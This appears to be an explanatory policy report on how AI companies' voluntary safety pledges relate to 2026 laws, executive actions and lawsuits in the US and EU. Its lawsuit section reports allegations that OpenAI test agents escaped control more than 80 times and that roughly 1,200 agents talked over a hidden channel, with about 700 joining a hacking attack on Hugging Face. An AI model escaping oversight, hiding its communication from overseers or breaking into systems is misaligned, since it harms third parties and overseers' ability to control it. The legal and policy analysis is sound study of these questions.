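Meta refused to sign the European code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of it. A company that refused to sign at the Seoul summit had no obligations, but Meta must still comply with the AI Act and show the European Commission by other means that it does. Companies have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply with the Act.

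For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, a $1 million fine in California is about 26 minutes of sales, while a fine of 3 percent of revenue in Europe is $600 million. If regulators had a 25 percent chance of proving a violation, the expected fine would be $250,000 in California and up to $150 million in Europe. The California figure would hardly deter a company tempted to skip a week of testing, although the company would also have to consider the publicity and the possibility of several violations at once.

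### Which duties began as promises

Many of the new duties resemble something that companies had already promised, but resemblance alone does not prove that one came from the other.

| Legal duty | Earlier company promise | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework with thresholds (California) | Companies' own frameworks from 2023; Seoul, 2024 | Strong. The law's findings describe such frameworks as existing industry practice |
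| Publish changes to it, with reasons (California) | Seoul, 2024 | Nearly the same duty |
| Secure unreleased model weights (California) | White House, 2023 | Similar wording |
| Report on each new model (California) | White House, 2023 | Weaker, since developers published such reports before 2023 |
| Hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable (EU code) | Seoul, 2024 | Similar content |
| Report incidents to the state on a deadline; protect whistleblowers (California) | No close equivalent | Lawmakers added these |
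| Annual independent audits (Illinois) | No joint promise until September 2026 | The law came first |

The most direct evidence that voluntary pledges shaped the law is in SB 53's findings. The legislature noted that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough for the public to rely on. Lawmakers could therefore use the existing frameworks as a model, and had a reason to make them compulsory.

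The promises probably also made the law easier to pass. A company that already had a framework would face little extra cost, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before the legislature voted on it. But there was other pressure for a law, and California might well have passed one without any company pledges, though it would probably have looked different. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and then commissioned an expert report that informed SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he justified state action partly by "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

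California did not make the most demanding part of the Seoul text, the commitment to halt, a general duty. SB 53 requires a company to halt only if the company's own framework does, and fewer than half of the Seoul signatories had written conditions for halting both development and deployment. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller developers may need regulation later and that safety will depend partly on companies "taking due care".

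Audits went in the opposite direction, from law to pledge. Illinois adopted its audit requirement in July 2026, about two months before the companies agreed to outside auditors in the White House accord. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 9 September Newsom also signed two laws that set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. The companies may have promised audits partly because they could see that states would soon require them. If so, their promise brought forward by a year or more audits that Illinois would have required anyway.

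### The blocked bills in Washington

Some senators wanted a much stronger law than California's. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government stop the release of unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws.

The dates matter for deciding whether the accord killed this effort:

| Date in September 2026 | Event |
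|---|---|
| 14 | News reports describe the draft Senate bill |
| 16 | Semafor reports that the window for a law before the midterm elections is essentially shut |
| 17 | News reports say the Senate has blocked a bill for an AI "kill switch" |
| 29, early morning | Semafor reports that bipartisan talks have stalled |
| 29, later | Six companies sign the accord; Republicans block the bill for mandatory safety reviews |

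*Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) gave a bleak forecast almost two weeks before the signing. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by the morning of the 29th, it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. The signing cannot have caused this breakdown, because journalists had already reported it. Senators may have expected some voluntary deal, but nobody has shown that this expectation changed a vote.

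The two bills were blocked without a vote that would have shown whether a majority of senators supported them. The Republican John Kennedy had asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act (Anadolu Agency, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Under that procedure, one objection is enough to stop a bill. A Republican objected to the Democrat Mark Warner's bill, which Warner promised to keep pushing (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026).

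President Trump's statements are better evidence for the claim that pledges delay law. On 19 September he promised that his administration would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth, and on the day of the accord he told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. He was plainly treating self-regulation as an alternative to new rules. But he had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month, so he would probably have opposed a safety law even if no company had offered a pledge. Still, the accord gave him a better answer to critics, which could make a difference in a close vote.

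Not all the companies were using their pledges to argue against legislation. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic supported a comprehensive AI bill that was still before Congress (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Their support commits them to little while the bill has little chance of passing, and one federal law could suit them better than several state laws. Still, their public support makes it hard to argue that these two companies signed the accord to prevent that law.

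### Attempts to override state laws

Pledges would most clearly take the place of law if the federal government cancelled state rules and offered only voluntary commitments. It has tried several times to cancel state rules. In 2025 Congress considered a ban on state regulation of AI as part of a larger bill, then removed it. Supporters tried again that autumn with a provision in the annual defence bill. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress on 25 November to oppose the provision. Congress left it out.

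The administration then looked for ways to act without Congress. California's attorney general objected to a Federal Communications Commission inquiry into overriding state AI laws (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*). In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

All of this happened before the accord, but the accord could make it more important. A company that wants to get rid of SB 53 can now point to a national commitment with controls, auditors and dates, and argue that a state law is unnecessary. However, the accord does not require companies to publish their safety frameworks or report incidents externally, so it would not replace California's requirements.

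Overriding state law need not mean less regulation. The draft Senate bill would have replaced state rules for companies with a federal duty of care, backed by a power to block releases. The states' attorneys general would have faced a harder choice over that bill than over the defence bill.

### A voluntary scheme that was hard to refuse

The June 2026 executive order does not fit either claim well. It set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release and stated that it created no licensing requirement. On paper, a company could decline the review and release its model without waiting.

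On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. These laws limit who may receive sensitive technology abroad and can also cover foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare concluded that the administration had in practice created a licensing system.

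A company that refuses a review under the order risks having its model withdrawn for an unknown length of time. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, less than the longest review, so a company that knew its withdrawal would be that short might lose fewer days by refusing. But a 25 percent chance of losing a model for six months would mean an expected loss of about 45 days, which makes a 30-day wait look attractive. Taking a product away from customers who already rely on it also does a company more harm than launching it late.

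These events do not prove that the government was punishing Anthropic for declining a review. But other developers could see what officials were able to do, and they would remember export controls even if the government's later requests did not mention them. This is a stronger incentive to comply than anything in the Seoul or New Delhi texts.

The testing scheme has the drawbacks of a licence without some of the protections. When a legislature creates a licensing system, it normally sets a standard that applicants must meet, a deadline for a decision and a right of appeal. Because the testing framework is still secret, outsiders can't tell whether the White House treats companies alike. The scheme may well make companies test more, but it relies on the government's discretion, and a future administration could stop asking them to.

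### Can a court enforce a public promise?

Members of the public usually cannot sue to enforce a company's public safety pledge, because the company receives nothing in exchange for it and so it is not normally a contract. Plaintiffs have to show instead that the company broke a law. The most useful one in California is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive.

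California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used this law on 16 November 2026 to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and, during testing, removed safeguards that it uses in its public products. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

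The complaint also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance. That claim concerns danger to the community, so Bonta could win on it even if the court found none of the company's statements misleading. According to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), he wants to force the company to change its business practices. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major developer had identified. That reply does not answer the accusation that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions, though it might persuade a court that the problem is difficult.

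The attorney general's theory works better for statements of fact than for promises about the future. A court can compare "We monitor every test" with the company's records, but "We will prioritise safety research" is too vague to prove false. A specific promise, such as Anthropic's old promise to pause, generally counts as deception only if the company did not intend to keep it when it made it. Anthropic withdrew that promise openly, so a suit over it would probably fail.

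This gives lawyers a reason to advise their clients to promise less, because a company that publishes exact, checkable statements about its safeguards takes a legal risk that a vaguer rival avoids. SB 53 partly corrects this by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but they can still word it cautiously.

Private groups have sued too, but they must usually also show that the conduct cost them money or property. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September over the same attack and said it had diverted staff and money to respond. LASST relies on California's anti-hacking law, which it enforces through the Unfair Competition Law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). It wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation, and seeks no damages.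 OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

LASST's case does not depend on a broken pledge. LASST alleges in its complaint that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and about 700 joined the attack, and it argues that OpenAI is responsible for what they did. Another California law, AB 316, bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. If LASST wins, developers will have a legal reason to contain their agents, regardless of what they signed in Washington or Seoul.

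On 12 November four advocacy groups, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings at length, including Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly". Those warnings show that the companies knew of the danger, but they are not promises, and a judge may hesitate to stop an entire industry under a law about business practices.

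Other plaintiffs object to the promises themselves. After Amodei and Altman agreed in September that AI development should slow down, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action. Lau and colleagues report that the users accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. The companies could therefore face these plaintiffs as well as others who want them to stop. No court has yet decided whether the companies' public statements amounted to an agreement.

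Many of the other suits against OpenAI are about everyday products. Eight states filed separate but coordinated complaints on 14 October, and many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta over social media (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A Texas suit accuses the company of releasing a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). If these states win, they will strengthen the general rule that a company must not mislead people about safety, but the cases are unlikely to settle what a summit pledge requires.

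Bonta also has a promise from OpenAI that was binding from the start. OpenAI needed his approval to restructure in 2025, and he obtained an agreement that included security commitments, according to a Politico report cited in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). One commitment was an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. This resembles the board committee in the White House accord, but Bonta could have refused to approve the restructuring, and he can take OpenAI to court if it breaks the promise.
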